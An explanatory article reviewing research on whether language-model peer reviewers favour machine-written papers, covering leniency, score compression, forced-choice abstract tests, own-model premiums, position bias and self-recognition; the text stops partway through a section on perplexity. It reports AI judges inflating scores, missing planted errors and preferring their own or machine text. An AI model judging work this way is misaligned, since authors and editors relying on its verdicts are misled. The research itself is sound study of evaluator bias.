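# Do AI Reviewers Favor Machine-Written Papers?

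## What it means for an AI reviewer to favor machine-written papers

In peer review, researchers judge a colleague's paper before a journal or conference agrees to publish it. Authors now write with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and reviewers review with them. An LLM reviewing a paper may therefore be judging text that it or another LLM wrote, and several research teams have tested whether it then gives a higher score than the research deserves. Most of these teams use data from machine learning conferences, especially the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), because it puts submissions, reviews and scores online, including those of rejected papers.

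### How an LLM reviewer works

An LLM reviewer is a language model that reads a manuscript and produces a review and a score, with no human deciding the score. For example, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave 300 ICLR papers to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In a prompt they published in full, they told each model to act as an ICLR 2026 reviewer and consider the problem, the motivation, the support for the claims and the significance. Each review had fixed fields for a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors, a rating and a confidence level. The rating could be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, where 4 means just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it. Other teams use a scale from 1 to 10.

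Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, ran 23,652 such reviews at an average cost of 5.8 cents each. When a model rated the same paper twice, the two ratings differed in 5 to 38% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it wrote a review before choosing a rating. Careful experimenters therefore run each review more than once and average the ratings.

Official use of AI reviewers is still limited in 2026. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, surveyed 111 AI conferences and medical journals in May and found two that run their own AI reviewing: the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*. In the largest deployment so far, AAAI attached a machine review to each of the 22,977 papers it fully reviewed. The reviews contained comments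 but no ratings or recommendations. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) describes a reasoning model, supplied by OpenAI, that works through several stages with search and custom tools. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on six of nine criteria, though 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would likely have caught. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) offered Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which gave feedback on about 4,500 papers, only to their authors.

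Unofficial use is much wider. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a text detector labeled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21%, as AI-generated. Those reviews include scores, but a detector cannot show who chose them. It therefore cannot distinguish an LLM reviewer, which sets the score itself, from an LLM-assisted review, which a human submits after using a model for part of the work but still setting the score.

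ICML tried to draw this line in its 2026 reviewing rules. Its permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, while its conservative policy banned LLMs entirely. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomized the policy for a subset of papers and reviewers and found average scores of 3.31 and 3.32. That near-zero difference reflects the effect of the rules more than the effect of LLM use, since 22.5% of the conservative group later reported using an LLM anyway and 36.5% of the permissive group reported at least one forbidden use.

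### What counts as machine-written

Authors also use models to varying degrees. In the lightest use, a person writes the paper and a model revises the wording, which produces a machine-rewritten manuscript. In heavier use, people do the research and a model drafts the text from their results. The heaviest use is an AI scientist system, software that uses language models to carry research from idea to finished paper with little human input. A machine-written manuscript is one whose text a model drafted, whether people or software did the research.

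ICLR requires authors to disclose their use of LLMs, and the statements give a rough idea of how common each kind of use is. Leysen and colleagues read the statements from 160 submissions to ICLR 2027. Authors reported help with the text or similar light tasks in 61 submissions, with code in 37, and with ideas, analysis or interpretation in another 37. In 24, they reported that an AI had done research work largely on its own. The remaining paper used AI only as part of its method. It is hard to tell from such statements whether a model drafted the paper because, as Leysen and colleagues point out, "assist with writing this paper" can mean fixing the grammar or a good deal more.

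When a model only polishes a paper, it changes the wording but not the research. An AI scientist system produces both, so a high score for its paper could be a response to either.

### Favoritism, and why average scores do not measure it

Take two manuscripts that report the same science and differ only in who wrote the words, one a human and the other a model. Favoritism is the score an LLM reviewer gives to the machine-written version minus the score it gives to the human-written version, averaged over many such pairs. Write *R*(*s*, *m*) for the score of science *s* in machine wording and *R*(*s*, *h*) for the score of the same science in human wording:

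$$\text{favoritism} = \text{average of } \big[R(s,m) - R(s,h)\big]$$

Pairs like these hardly exist in the wild. What does exist is a pile of machine-written papers and a pile of human-written ones, on different topics and of different merit, and the temptation is to subtract one average from the other. That raw gap has two parts:

$$\text{raw gap} = \text{favoritism} + \text{difference in the science}$$

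Here the difference in the science means the score the machine-written papers' research would get in human wording, minus the score the human-written papers get. Suppose the machine-written papers average 6.5 and the human-written ones 6.0, a raw gap of 0.5 points. If the machine-written papers' research would also have averaged 6.5 in human wording, there is no favoritism. If it would have averaged 5.5, favoritism is a full point, twice the raw gap. A raw gap of zero doesn't rule out favoritism, because higher scores for machine wording can offset weaker research.

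Besides the science, one thing that varies with authorship is the disclosure of AI use. Leysen and colleagues took 150 ICLR 2027 submissions and replaced only the statement on AI use. A statement that AI had done all the work lowered the average rating from every reviewer they tested, by 0.22 to 4.12 points on a ten-point scale, while a statement that AI had helped with the writing made no significant difference. A comparison of openly AI-authored papers with human ones would mix this penalty with any effect of the papers' wording.

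Surface features could also produce a raw gap. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM and human ratings of 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions. Relative to human ratings, LLM ratings were 0.74 to 0.91 points higher for papers with long titles than for papers with short ones, after adjustment for other features and for the text of the paper. This is a correlation, and a title carries content as well as style. Still, if machine-written papers happened to have longer titles, that difference could create a raw gap.

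The closest practical approach to a true pair is to have a model rewrite a human paper and give both versions to the same reviewer. Baumann and colleagues did this, and *Style over Substance?* (2026) did it with 504 ICLR papers. But rewriting can still change the scientific content. Most of the edits that Baumann and colleagues examined were stylistic, with more hedging and more words like "robust", but some rewrites added interpretations that were not grounded in the experiments.

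### Candidate causes

Favoritism in this sense need not be unfair. Conference review forms have a separate mark for presentation, and a clearer account of the same experiment arguably earns a better one. Whether a preference is a bias depends on its cause. Four possible causes recur, and each predicts a different pattern. They are an own-model premium, which a judge gives only to its own text; a preference shared by models for phrasing familiar to them; polish; and real quality. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model could easily have predicted the text. The first two causes can combine in self-preference, where a model judge scores its own output above equally good output from others.

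| Cause | If a different model writes the paper | If a different model reviews it | If human experts judge the same papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-model premium | The extra score vanishes unless writer and reviewer match | The extra score moves to the new reviewer's own text | Experts see no difference |
| Shared preference for familiar phrasing | The extra score stays for most writer models | It stays for most reviewer models | Experts see no difference |
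| Polish | The extra score follows how clean the prose is; a good human editor earns it too | It stays | Experts give more for presentation, but no more for soundness or contribution |
| Real quality | The extra score follows the merit of the paper, whichever model wrote it | It stays for any reviewer that can tell strong papers from weak ones | Experts prefer the same papers |

An own-model premium is the easiest of the four causes to isolate, because having several reviewers each score papers from several writers will reveal it. The other three produce similar results in the middle columns, and separating them requires human experts or a control in which a human editor does the polishing. The causes can also act together, and their patterns then add up.

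In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers scored AI-written and expert-written research proposals about the same, near 3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written proposals an average of 4.47 and the human-written ones 3.59, while ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47. Two other AI reviewers also favored the AI-written proposals. The proposals differed in content, which could contribute to the gap, but the similar human scores make better science an unlikely explanation. A preference for AI-written proposals, shared across the AI reviewers, fits the results best. Reviewers may also favor proposals written by their own model, but the averages can't show this because they combine proposals from several writers.

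Human experts are a noisy standard for judging AI reviewers. In a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference, which Leysen and colleagues cite, two committees judged the same 882 submissions, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. This noise averages out over enough papers. A stronger objection to relying on experts is that models may see merit that experts miss. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-written reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. If that holds generally, the fact that experts see no difference doesn't prove that there is none. But their result concerns the reviews, and a model can write an excellent critique and still give the paper a nearly uninformative score.

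### Leniency and score compression

AI reviewers' scores are commonly wrong in two ways. Leniency is giving papers higher scores than human reviewers give them, whoever wrote the papers. Qin and colleagues measure it as the model's score minus the average human score, averaged over papers. Score compression is giving nearly the same score to strong and weak papers.

Both appear in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), an audit of two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The core sample was 150 ICLR 2026 submissions: 50 that human reviewers had scored as clear rejects, 50 borderline and 50 clear accepts. Each model reviewed each paper three times without knowing who wrote it. The human scores for the three groups averaged 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. Given only the text, the models scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2. They therefore scored the worst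 papers about 3.6 points higher than human reviewers did but the best only slightly higher, and the range across groups shrank from 3.4 points to 0.2. (The models scored from 1 to 10 and ICLR's reviewers from 0 to 10 in steps of two, which might account for a few tenths of a point.) The models' scores were probably too high partly because they missed the papers' flaws. Alharbi planted 145 detectable errors in 55 manuscripts, and the models caught 12.1% of them, or 22.2% when told to cross-check.

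Neither fault is favoritism. A reviewer that gives every paper a 7 gives both versions of a paper the same score. But its scores can look like favoritism if the machine-written papers at a conference are mostly weak and the human-written ones mostly borderline. On Alharbi's figures, human reviewers would give the machine-written papers 3.4 and the human-written ones 5.4, while the LLM reviewer would give both about 7. The LLM reviewer's scores would be 3.6 points higher than the human reviewers' for the machine-written papers, but only 1.6 points higher for the human-written ones. It would seem to favor machine writing by two points, even though who wrote the papers had no effect on its scores.

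This is a real problem for anyone who looks in conference data for an interaction effect, meaning an extra score when the paper and the review are both machine-assisted. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) found in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* that fully LLM-generated reviews gave higher scores than human reviews at every level of paper quality, and that these scores barely rose from the weakest papers to the strongest.

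Even if an AI reviewer is equally lenient toward all papers, its scores mislead when compared with scores from other kinds of reviewer. In a sample of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, Baumann and colleagues got average scores of 7.3 from a GPT reviewer, 6.1 from a Claude reviewer and 4.3 from humans. A machine-written paper that gets a 6 from the GPT reviewer is therefore below that reviewer's average, even though it is above the human average.

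The two faults, leniency and failure to separate good papers from bad, do not always occur together. Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5 was lenient on 50 ICLR 2026 papers, giving them an average of 6.8 where humans gave 4.3. But it still scored accepted papers 0.87 points above rejected ones, compared with a human gap of 1.53. Llama 4 Scout gave accepted papers 8.00 and rejected ones 8.03. In the study by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human median of 4 on rejected papers, so they showed little or no leniency there. But both gave a median of 6 to ordinary accepted papers and to the top papers chosen for talks, where the human medians were 5.33 and 6.5. Some models are stricter than people. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored papers from two conferences about half a point below the human reviewers, while Llama-3.3-70B scored papers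 from another conference 2.43 points above them.

An AI reviewer's calibration depends heavily on its instructions, so a calibration figure applies only to a model with a particular prompt. When Qin and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be as selective as a senior committee member and to choose the lower rating when undecided, its leniency fell from 1.46 points to 0.20. Its ranking of the papers hardly changed, and the correlation with the human ranking went from 0.377 to 0.387. Instructions also affect score compression. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) found that a Qwen model's scores bunched severely without guidelines and spread out when it was given the official NeurIPS guidelines.

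Newer models still score the same papers very differently. On 150 ICLR 2027 papers, Leysen and colleagues got average scores of 3.95 from Claude Haiku 5.5, 4.29 from Claude Sonnet 5.5, 6.60 from Gemini 4 Argon and 8.08 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. A four-point difference between reviewers would hide any plausible effect of wording, so a fair test has to use the same reviewer and change only the paper.

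Small effects can matter a great deal, because bunched scores leave many papers close to the cutoff. Leysen and colleagues simulated a venue that accepts the top 27.4% of papers on the ratings of a single AI reviewer. They then added a disclosure to one accepted paper at a time, stating that an AI agent had run the experiments. When the reviewer was a model called Jev, the disclosure lowered a finely graded version of the rating by 0.44 points. The share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 77 percentage points higher than after a second review without the disclosure.

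## Choosing between human and machine-written abstracts

A study can hold the research fixed by taking a paper by human authors, having a model write a second abstract for it, and asking a judge to choose between the two. Both abstracts describe the same work, so a judge that keeps choosing the machine version is responding to the abstract rather than the research. A forced choice also works with lenient judges, because a judge that would score every paper a 7 still has to pick one abstract.

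Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, ran this test on abstracts and similar tests on product descriptions and film summaries. They borrowed the design from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. They varied the writing style instead of the name, and did not tell the judge that a machine wrote one of the texts.

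### How the experiment worked

The team used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model wrote descriptions and judged those written by all five. The descriptions covered 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For the films, the human-written versions were plot summaries from Wikipedia.

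The team gave the writing model the full text of a paper without its abstract and told it to read the text and write an abstract. Without a word limit, the models wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the human ones, so the team added a limit that made the lengths roughly equal. The judging model then saw both abstracts and had to recommend exactly one paper for a literature review. According to *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, the judge had to say which paper would be more appropriate to include "based on the content of their abstracts".

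The judge answered in free text, and a second query extracted its choice. The percentages exclude trials with no clear choice. The team gave the judge each pair twice, reversing the order the second time.

A model might prefer machine abstracts because they are better. To allow for this, Laurito and colleagues had 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, make the same choices without knowing which texts were machine-written. The only machine texts the assistants saw were by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and unlike the models, they could say that they had no preference. The measure of bias is the excess over humans, which is the share of machine texts that models chose minus the share that people chose.

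### The excess over human judges

| Item | Writer | Models chose the machine text | Humans chose the machine text | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

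Models chose the machine-written abstract more often than people did, by 17 points when GPT-4 wrote it and 11 when GPT-3.5 did. For product descriptions the gap is more than three times as large, and models preferred the machine version while people preferred the human one. With GPT-4's abstracts, both groups leaned toward the machine version and differed only in how often they chose it. The product results are therefore weak evidence about peer review.

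The individual models varied a good deal. In 2024, Laurito and colleagues had only the two OpenAI models write, but used eight models as judges, most of them from slightly older generations than those in the published study. They reported these shares for abstracts:

| Judge | Chose GPT-3.5's abstract over the human one | Chose GPT-4's abstract over the human one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 77% |
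| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 54% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 73% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 64% | 79% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 50% | 52% |

Every judge chose GPT-4's abstracts at least 70% of the time, except the smallest model, whose choices were close to chance. Mixtral, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B all chose GPT-4's abstracts more often than GPT-4 did. Every other judge except the smallest Qwen model chose GPT-3.5's abstracts more often than GPT-3.5 did. These results hint that the preference is not mainly for a model's own text.

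### How much weight the human comparison can bear

The excess depends as much on the human figures as on the models' figures, and the human figures are less reliable. Laurito and colleagues call the human test preliminary and "not definitive". They recruited the assistants through an online job board, seeking diverse backgrounds rather than expertise in the papers' subjects.

The reported human preferences also depend on how ties are counted. In the 2024 data, the assistants compared GPT-4's abstracts with human ones 279 times. They chose the machine abstract 167 times and the human one 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, the counts were 114, 100 and 35. Laurito and colleagues reported that humans preferred the machine abstracts 60% of the time for GPT-4 and 46% for GPT-3.5. They divided the machine choices by all comparisons, including ties, so each tie lowered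 the percentage as much as a vote for the human abstract did.

A model with no preference cannot declare a tie. If it picks whichever text comes first, it picks the machine abstract in one of the two orders, which counts as half a vote for the machine. Splitting the human ties the same way raises the 2024 human shares to 64% and 53%. If the published human figures treat ties as the 2024 figures did, and ties were about as common, the excess on abstracts falls from 17 and 11 points to about 13 and 4.

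With roughly 250 comparisons per writer, sampling error alone is about six points in either direction. The total error is probably larger, because so few people made the choices that one assistant with unusual taste could shift the result. The excess for GPT-4's abstracts is probably too large to be explained by these errors, but the smaller excess for GPT-3.5's abstracts may not be.

In 2024, Laurito and colleagues found discrimination in their product experiment but called the paper experiment "inconclusive", since people also leaned toward GPT-4's abstracts and models might write better ones. They added that judging a paper partly by the style of its abstract is more defensible than judging a blender by its advertisement, because an abstract is a sample of the paper's own prose. In the published article, they report strong evidence of bias across the three experiments taken together, although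 the human figures for abstracts hardly changed between the two versions. For abstracts alone, the earlier caution still seems right.

Yu (2025), a computer scientist, responded to the published article in a letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. Yu argued that the models are not told who wrote a text, so they may be reacting to superficial regularities of style rather than to AI authorship itself. Human texts, especially crowdsourced or amateur ones, may also be less polished than machine texts with the same substance, in which case part of the measured bias would be a fair response to better writing. Yu asked for expert-written texts, controls for prose quality and a more diverse set of human evaluators, but did not object to the size of the panel.

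In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out that the abstracts came from real research papers, whose authors put substantial effort into them, and that online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions. They accept that the models may be reacting to style, but still consider this a fault, a kind of halo effect in which a judge treats an "AI style" as evidence that the thing described is better. They concede more about the human panel, agreeing that the gap between the models' choices and the panel's shows that models are out of line with people only if the panel's choices count as correct, and that larger and more diverse panels are needed.

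The reply deals well with the worry about amateur writers, at least for abstracts, but less well with the worry about polish. Researchers are experts in their subject and not necessarily in prose, and a research assistant from another field may not notice when an abstract is vague about the result that matters. A panel of experts might catch omissions in the machine abstracts and choose them less often, which would widen the excess. The experts might also like the machine abstracts more than the assistants did. Times Higher Education's *AI-authored abstracts ‘more authentic’ than human-written ones* (2024) reports that University of Waterloo researchers found abstracts written with AI help more authentic, clear and compelling than those by academics alone. If experts shared that preference, some of the 17 points would disappear.

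### Testing for an own-model premium

The same five models wrote and judged the texts, so the results for each kind of item form a five-by-five grid, with writers in the rows and judges in the columns. In the cells on the diagonal, a model judges its own text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used these grids to test whether models prefer their own writing beyond their general preference for machine text.

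He rebuilt the grids from the item-level counts in the original team's public repository, and all 75 cells matched the published values. The counts cover 21,828 valid trials, 4,779 of them on abstracts. They show that every run on abstracts used 93 papers, not 100.

A high number on the diagonal is not enough to show self-preference. GPT-4 might choose its own abstracts often because every judge likes them, or because GPT-4 likes machine text in general. Żatuchin separates these possibilities with the model

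$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the share of trials in which judge $j$ chose writer $i$'s text over the human one, and $\mu$ is the overall level. The writer effect $a_i$ is the tendency of all judges to choose writer $i$'s text. The judge effect $b_j$ is judge $j$'s tendency to choose machine text, whichever model wrote it. The term $[i=j]$ equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the own-model premium. The term $e_{ij}$ is noise.

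Suppose, using invented numbers, that the overall level is 0.61, judges choose GPT-4's abstracts 0.15 more often than the average writer's, and GPT-4 chooses machine text 0.02 more often than the average judge. With no premium, the model predicts that GPT-4 will choose its own abstracts 0.78 of the time, so only a higher share would point to a premium.

Each row and column of the grid contains exactly one diagonal cell, so the writer and judge effects cancel out. The estimate of $\gamma$ is therefore the average of the five diagonal cells minus the average of the other twenty. For abstracts, those averages are 0.605 and 0.615, so the models chose their own abstracts slightly less often than they chose each other's.

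| Item | Own text | Other models' text | Own-model premium | p-value | Smallest premium the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 0.74 | 0.046 |
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 0.24 | 0.045 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | 0.07 | 0.085 |
| All three pooled | | | +0.019 | 0.14 | 0.034 |

The p-values come from a permutation test. Five judges can be paired with five writers in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, and only one of these pairs each model with itself. Żatuchin computed the premium under all 120, treating Llama's choices, for instance, as if they were GPT-4's. If models favored their own text, the true pairing would give one of the largest premiums. The p-value is the share of pairings that give a premium at least as large as the true one, so it cannot go below 1/120, or about 0.008. On abstracts, 89 of the 120 pairings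 gave a premium at least that large, so p = 0.74.

A simpler count supports the same conclusion. For abstracts, only one of the five writer models was favored more by itself than by any other judge. Across all three grids, this was true of four writers out of fifteen, and chance alone would produce about three.

To check whether the test could have found a premium if there was one, Żatuchin simulated grids with a known premium and realistic noise. On abstracts, the test would have detected a premium of 0.05 in 88% of cases. The last column of the table gives the premium it would have detected 80% of the time. The simulations rest on a rough estimate of the noise, and he warns that the detection rates could be off by ten percentage points. The test could easily have missed a premium of one or two points.

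Any premium that judges give their own abstracts is too small to explain the excess over humans. The 95% interval for that premium runs from −0.046 to +0.027. Only one of the five judges of each writer's abstracts is the writer itself, so a premium at the top of the interval would add about half a percentage point to the average. The excess for GPT-4's abstracts is 17 points, or about 13 with ties split evenly.

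An own-model premium looks possible only for films, and the film data are poor. The cells of the film grid vary about seven times more than random sampling would produce, so the individual trials are not really independent. A more conventional regression treats each trial as separate evidence, which makes the film premium look highly significant. GPT-3.5 also failed to give a valid answer in more than 100 of its 500 film trials for every writer. In three runs of one film comparison, its share of machine choices went from 0.54 to 0.66 to 0.70. For abstracts, the cells vary about as much as random sampling would produce, and the trial-by-trial regression shows no premium either.

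The grids provide much less evidence about whether a model favors text by other models from the same company, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the only such pair. They chose each other's abstracts slightly less often than the statistical model predicts, but two cells are too few to support a conclusion.

Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. He declares this as a competing interest because it matters to the business whether models share one taste or each prefer their own. If they share one, the same machine-friendly text works on all of them. Readers can check the analysis against public data, and the main result on abstracts is a difference between two averages, so he had little room to choose a method that favored his interests.

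A bigger reservation is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin limits his finding to them. They are several generations behind the models that researchers now test as reviewers, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Newer models write differently and may be better at recognizing their own prose, so a preference for their own abstracts could have appeared since. Experiments on other tasks, such as summarizing and answering questions, have found self-preference in some models but not others.

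For these five models and these abstracts, the evidence mostly rules out only one candidate cause, that models prefer their own writing. Polish, a shared preference for familiar phrasing, or real quality that the assistants missed would also produce the observed pattern.

### Position bias

Models that compare two texts often favor the first or the second because of its position. Laurito and colleagues found that when comparing abstracts, Qwen2.5 chose the first text 40% of the time and Llama 3.1 chose it 58% of the time, with the other three models in between. Some models showed a stronger bias with other kinds of text. Llama 3.1 chose the first product description in 73% of trials, and GPT-4 did the same with film summaries.

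Showing each pair in both orders stops this habit from favoring either side, but it still distorts the result. A judge that always picks the first text will choose the machine version exactly half the time, whatever it thinks of the writing. Position bias therefore pulls every share toward 50% and hides part of any real preference. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text in 80% of cases and, in the remaining 20%, picks the machine text nine times out of ten. Its overall share of machine choices is

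$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$$

although it prefers the machine text 90% of the time whenever the content decides.

Żatuchin could measure the effect of position directly in the 27 runs for which the repository records which position the model chose. If the model chose the same position in both orders, position rather than content decided the item. Position decided 40% of the items in the median run, with a range of 8 to 84% across runs. When he removed those items, the share of a run's choices that went to the machine-written text changed by 0.145 on average and by as much as 0.424.

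Such large shifts could have hidden an own-model premium if models relied on position more when judging their own text. Llama 3.1 did this on products. Position decided 72% of its choices when it judged its own descriptions but only 26% when it judged other models', which made it seem to disfavor its own writing by almost 20 points. Among the items that content decided, the difference was +0.019. Across the four rows where this check was possible, such differences in reliance on position canceled out, with position deciding 42% of items when models judged their own text and 41% when they judged other models' text. Only one of those rows covers abstracts, and in it GPT-4 favored its own abstracts slightly less than the other judges did. Position bias therefore doesn't seem to explain the finding of no premium, though the evidence is thin.

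The models' excess over humans is harder to correct. Dropping the items decided by position would usually raise the models' share, since those choices split evenly. A fair comparison would then also drop the human ties, which raises the human share.

### Real and invented conference abstracts

Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating science*, had people and a model rate abstracts one at a time, as reviewers would. They ran the experiment during the review process of a 2023 conference on judgment and decision-making. They mixed 20 abstracts written by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), one for each of 20 subfields, in with the real submissions. The prompt asked for a title and an abstract with hypotheses, methods and analyses, so ChatGPT made up the studies as well as the text. The human reviewers were 217 researchers who had submitted to the conference, and the AI reviewer was GPT-4. Both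 rated the quality of the research from 0 to 10, and the final sample had 245 abstracts rated by both.

The human reviewers rated the real research 2.79 points higher than the invented research. GPT-4 rated it 0.12 points higher, a difference well within random variation. GPT-4 also gave abstracts higher ratings overall than people did. When Shcherbiak and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-4o, a newer model, the results did not change significantly.

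As in the forced-choice experiment, the model judged machine-written abstracts more favorably than people did. But GPT-4 rated the two groups about equally, with the real abstracts very slightly ahead. In their discussion, Shcherbiak and colleagues write that AI evaluations inflate ratings while "significantly favoring its own output", but their regression doesn't show that preference. The machine-written abstracts also weren't strictly GPT-4's own output, since GPT-3.5 had written them.

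The result has at least two explanations. GPT-4 may have marked the invented studies down for weaker science but offset the penalty because it favored their prose. Or it may have been lenient toward poor work, failing to detect how weak the studies were. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the invented abstracts differed from the real ones in both science and wording. GPT-4's ratings did reflect quality to some extent, correlating with human ratings at 0.23, compared with 0.38 between two human reviewers of the same abstract.

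The human gap of 2.79 points may also overstate the difference in quality. The reviewers knew that one of their four abstracts came from an AI, and they were good at spotting it. They rated the machine abstracts 4.15 points higher than the real ones on a 0-to-10 scale of how likely an abstract was to be AI-generated. Shcherbiak and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have marked an abstract down because they suspected a machine wrote it. GPT-4 could not tell the two kinds apart when asked, but it could still have been influenced by a style it failed to identify.

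### From a forced choice to a review

A preference in a forced choice may be too small to matter in a score. Suppose a judge's impression of any abstract varies randomly with standard deviation σ, measured in rating points, and machine wording adds an average of *d* points. The chance that the judge chooses the machine abstract is then

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 78% corresponds to *d* of about 1.1σ. If the judge's impressions vary by a tenth of a point, machine wording is worth about a tenth of a point, which would rarely change a decision. If they vary by a full point, it is worth more than a point and could carry many papers over the cutoff. Laurito and colleagues did not collect ratings, so the size of the effect on a review scale is unknown.

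The judges' task also differed from a reviewer's. They were deciding whether a paper belonged in a literature review, which depends on its relevance and on how clearly the abstract states what the paper did. A conference reviewer has to assess soundness and originality, which can't be verified from an abstract alone. The two abstracts may also have differed in substance, because each writer chose which of the paper's findings to mention. If the model included more of the results, the judges could have preferred its abstract for that information rather than its style.

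An LLM reviewer reads the whole manuscript, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. The methods, tables and proofs give it far more evidence about the research, and that might outweigh the effect of the wording. But a machine-written manuscript uses the favored style throughout, while in this experiment the style appeared in only one paragraph.

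## Whether AI judges prefer their own text, familiar text or better text

The experiments on abstracts do not show why models choose machine-written text more often than people do. Most of the evidence on causes comes from studies outside peer review, in which a model judges news summaries, chatbot answers, solutions to math problems or computer code. These texts are much shorter than papers, but a program can check the answers to many of the tasks, so researchers can often tell whether a judge was right to favor a text.

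### Recognizing one's own text

One early idea was that AI judges favor their own text because they recognize it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model, all now several generations old. The models summarized 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model was then given its own summary alongside one by another model or a person. One task was to identify which summary it had written, and the other was to choose the better one.

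Before any extra training, GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly when the other summary was written by a human. Panickssery and colleagues had no human verdicts to compare with, but the models' verdicts can't all be right. If both models applied the same standards and GPT-4 chose its own summary over Llama 2's 70% of the time, Llama 2 would choose its own 30% of the time. But for every pair of models, the two rates added up to more than 100%.

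The team then used fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) to change how well the models recognized their own writing. After training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognized their own summaries with over 90% accuracy and preferred them more than before. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, and the effects of training on one news collection carried over to the other.

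This makes it likely that recognition and preference are connected, but Panickssery and colleagues say the correlation does not prove that one causes the other. They did rule out some other explanations. Judges slightly preferred the original model's summaries to the fine-tuned model's, so the training had not simply made the summaries better. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference, so the link was not specific to recognition training. The team also labeled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that now carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2. Even the XSUM result only shows how models behave when told who wrote a text, and an LLM reviewer usually isn't told.

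At least two other explanations remain. Both tasks asked the model to choose between two summaries, so training that rewarded it for identifying its own could also have led it to choose its own when asked about quality. Or some property of a model's text could make it both easier to recognize and more attractive. Predictable wording is the leading candidate.

### Familiar phrasing

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It can do the same for a text that already exists, and the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear show how familiar the text is to the model. Perplexity combines them into one number. For a text of *N* tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

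$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it.

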